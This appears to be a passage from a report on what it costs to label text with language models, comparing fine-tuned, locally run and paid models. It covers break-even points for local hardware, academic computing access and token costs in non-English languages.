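|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | Fine-tuned | 79.7% | Hundreds to thousands of dollars to build |
| Confli-mBERT | Fine-tuned | 75.8% | $5–15 to fine-tune |
| ConflLlama | Fine-tuned | 72.9% | Not given |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Paid service | 65.9% | $45 per run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Paid service | 61.0% | $85 per run |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Paid service | 56.5% | $17 per run |
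| Qwen2.5-14B | Prompted locally | 51.9% | No fee |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Prompted locally | 31.3% | No fee |
| Gemma 2-9B | Prompted locally | 31.1% | No fee |

DeepSeek V3.2 is an open-weight model, but Meher paid to use a hosted copy. Confli-mBERT runs on an ordinary laptop, where it classified 37,709 attacks in five and a half minutes. Meher concludes that a paid service is the least attractive option whenever labelled training data exist or researchers can create them.

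But the $5 to $15 doesn't include the cost of the 170,623 human labels. Hakimi and colleagues paid crowdworkers about 8 cents per label, and at that rate these labels would cost about $14,000. Meher could use an existing database, but a researcher with new categories would have to pay for labels.

The prompt also named the categories without defining them. The main text says it contained no worked examples, but the appendix prints five. The paid models rarely agreed with the human coders on which attacks were of unknown type. Their F1 scores for this category, which reflect both false alarms and missed cases, were between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.65 for ConfliBERT. About a tenth of the labels were "unknown", so this category may explain a third of the 14-point gap between Gemini and ConfliBERT. A definition would probably have helped, as codebooks did in Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments.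 On bombings, which are easy to recognise from the description, Gemini did about as well as the fine-tuned models.

### Newer models on a laptop

The three models that Meher prompted locally date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion weights. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, got much better results from newer models. Hilbig tested nine models on 34 classification tasks from political science, using the original coding instructions wherever possible. Five were open-weight models with 14 to 31 billion weights that ran on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. The other four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran through paid services.

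In Hilbig's comparison, the best paid model for each task beat the best local one by an average of only 0.015 in F1, and a local model did at least as well on nine tasks. The gap was about 0.05 on complex tasks with many categories or several labels per text. Hilbig picked the best models after seeing the results, which a researcher can't do without labelled examples, and therefore recommends labelling 100 to 300 texts by hand and testing several models on them.

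The laptop was slow but usable. Gemma 4 26B typically took 7 minutes to label 500 texts, and the more accurate Gemma 4 31B took 29. At those speeds, 100,000 texts would take about one day with the 26B model and four days with the 31B. Putting ten texts in each prompt saved time, but on one task it made 72% of Gemma 4 26B's answers unusable.

For simple categories, a much smaller model may be enough. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) fine-tuned small classifiers on four standard English datasets. The classifiers matched or beat prompted commercial models such as GPT-4o at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost.

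### The whole bill

The price of one run is only part of what a labelling project costs. For a paid service,

price per text = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

total cost = price per text × (texts × full runs + test texts × prompt trials) + human labels × price per label

Suppose a company wants to label 100,000 complaints. Each prompt contains 850 tokens of instructions and a complaint of 150 tokens, and the model replies with 30. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a million tokens of input and output cost $0.10 and $0.50 with Claude Haiku 5.5, $2 and $10 with Sonnet 5.5, and $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2, as of 1 December 2026. With Sonnet, the price per text is

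1,000 × $0.000002 + 30 × $0.00001 = $0.0023

The developer tries 20 prompts on 300 hand-labelled complaints, then labels all 100,000. To find out whether the conclusions depend on the model or the wording, the developer repeats the full run with eight other combinations, which makes nine in total, as in Messing's test with three judges and three prompts. If the other models cost the same and a human label costs $1, the bill is:

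| | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompt trials on 300 texts | $0.69 | $13.80 | $55 |
| Final run | $11.50 | $230 | $920 |
| Eight more full runs | $92 | $1,840 | $7,360 |
| 300 human labels | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Total | $404 | $2,384 | $8,635 |

The repeat runs cost eight times as much as the final run. Prompt trials are cheap here only because they use a small sample; trying all 20 prompts on the full dataset with Sonnet would cost $4,600. Meher estimates that a whole project costs 5 to 20 times as much as a single run, because researchers keep rerunning the data while they improve the prompt. With Haiku, even nine full runs cost less than the human labels, so the only way to save much money would be to skip validation, which would be a bad idea.

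The price of labelling the same texts also depends on how the model is used. If Sonnet wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each label, the price per text would more than triple. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait, as most labelling requests can.

### Where a local model breaks even

A local model has a fixed cost and then costs little per text. Leaving out electricity, staff time and the validation labels that both options need,

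break-even number of texts = fixed cost ÷ price per text on the paid service

The fixed cost varies widely. Fine-tuning a small classifier costs at most $15 by Meher's figures, or $331 if the developer also buys 3,800 human labels, as Hakimi and colleagues did. A laptop like Hilbig's might cost $2,500. For the largest open-weight models, *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) gives hardware costs from $60,000 for Qwen3-235B to $240,000 for Kimi-K2.

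| What the developer pays for | Break-even against Haiku 5.5 | Against Sonnet 5.5 | Against Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with existing labels ($15) | 130,000 texts | 6,500 | 1,600 |
| Fine-tuning and 3,800 labels ($331) | 2.9 million | 144,000 | 36,000 |
| Laptop ($2,500) | 22 million | 1.1 million | 270,000 |
| Server for Qwen3-235B ($60,000) | 520 million | 26 million | 6.5 million |

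Every repeat run counts towards these totals, so processing the 906,000 texts in the example with Sonnet would cost nearly as much as the laptop. At Haiku's price, Gemma 4 26B would have to run on the laptop day and night for about seven months to break even. A researcher who already owns a suitable laptop saves money from the start, not counting their own time. Staff time can easily determine which option is cheaper, since one day of setting up software at $50 an hour costs as much as labelling 174,000 texts with Sonnet.

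A local model should be compared with the cheapest commercial model that does the job, which is often not the best one. In Hilbig's tests, GPT-5.4-nano cost about $4 for 16,425 labels and scored 0.632, while GPT-5.5 would have cost about $71 and scored 0.660. A local model breaks even sooner when it simulates users, because a conversation costs more than a label, at between 0.6 and 18 cents in Jain and Sandhu's comparison.

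### Changing prices and private data

Meher warns that a project's costs are hard to predict, because prices for the paid models in the comparison had changed by a factor of 1.5 to 3 within a year. Prices for cheaper models have since fallen sharply. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5. Its newer tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, produces about 30% more tokens from the same text, so processing that text costs about an eighth as much as before. Meher's $85 run would now cost about $11, or $5.50 at the discounted rate, which is no more than the cost of fine-tuning Confli-mBERT.

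OpenAI has made similar price cuts. Its cheapest current-generation model cost $0.20 per million input tokens in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*. In September, OpenAI charged half that for the successor, GPT-6 Luna. The best models remain expensive. GPT-6 Astra, for example, costs $10 per million input tokens.

Some researchers can't use a commercial service, however low its price, because they aren't allowed to send their data to a company. Meher points out that descriptions of attacks can contain sensitive details about victims, and that sending them to a foreign company may breach European privacy law or an agreement with the data provider. Running a model on the researcher's own machine avoids this problem.

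Some data can't leave a secure facility, even for the researcher's own laptop. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) describes a competition to predict who would have a child, partly from confidential population registers. Teams could use these records only on secure systems, and only from the European Economic Area and a few other countries. Three teams needed GPUs, and the facility offered about 1,200 node-hours in total. One of them fine-tuned the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B there, while another failed to produce a valid entry, mainly because the system was difficult to work with.

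### Universities and public computing

Most university groups can afford to label data with a small model, but would find it much harder to afford training assistants and simulated users. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. If four GPUs were as powerful as those used in the original work and nobody else needed them, the 600 GPU-hours that Suh and colleagues needed to train one assistant would take about six days, and the first stage of MIMESIS would take more than five weeks.

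Budgets also differ between universities in the same country. Allen and Taufer compared computing research spending at 146 leading US research universities. The median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to strengthen research, and $14.9 million elsewhere. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) reports that 55 of 64 universities had their own computing cluster, but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences did. Some clusters served only particular research groups, and others required a peer-reviewed proposal. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users at Australian institutions in 2024, though individual institutions may differ widely from that average.

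Public schemes fill part of the gap. The US programme ACCESS gives researchers time on shared supercomputers and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Small requests get quick approval, while large ones face competitive review. Meher's study used ACCESS computing. A newer scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

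From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of these national resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The schemes' future is unsettled. The current grant for ACCESS ends in 2027, and the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a centre to run the pilot's permanent successor.

More computing power doesn't guarantee better research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language processing and found that a small group reported most of the GPU capacity, but citations and awards were spread much more widely. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found a stronger link between computing power and citations in research on large general-purpose models, but it also found highly cited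 papers from institutions with less computing power. We can't tell from these links how many projects researchers never started because they lacked the machines.

### Languages that need more tokens

People who work in languages other than English often pay more for the same content, because tokenizers split their text into more pieces. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in 2,009 sentences translated into 25 languages and scripts of India. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Odia 5 times and Santali nearly 14 times. The paper estimates that a customer-service chatbot that costs about $600 a month in English on GPT-4o would cost about $3,000 in Odia.

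The penalty is smaller for labelling, because the instructions can stay in English. In the earlier example, only the complaint's 150 tokens would grow fivefold in Odia, so the prompt would rise from 1,000 tokens to about 1,600, or 60%. The extra cost would be much higher for a simulated user that writes in Odia.

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a median tokens-per-word ratio of 1.88 for African languages with GPT-5's tokenizer, and 7.4 for Amharic. This measure overstates the gap for languages such as Zulu that express more in each word. Exchange rates add to the cost because some providers, such as Anthropic, accept payment only in dollars. By Somide's figures, a $1,000 bill cost 900,000 Nigerian naira in January 2024 and 1.36 million in June 2026, an increase of 51%.

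Running a model locally avoids the per-token fee but not the extra tokens, which slow the model down and use more memory. Some open-weight models need more of these extra tokens than commercial ones. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports that Bengali takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o and about 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Others do better, such as Gemma 4, which lowers the ratio for Amharic to about 2.5. Sarvam-30B, built for Indian languages, needs at most 2.5 times as many tokens as English for any of the 25 that Arimbur and colleagues tested.

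Developers can also change an open-weight model's tokenizer. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) added tokens for characters that the tokenizer had split into several pieces. In tests on 12 languages with Llama 3.2 1B, the shorter token sequences often produced internal activations similar to those from the original sequences, which suggests that the model could still interpret the text.
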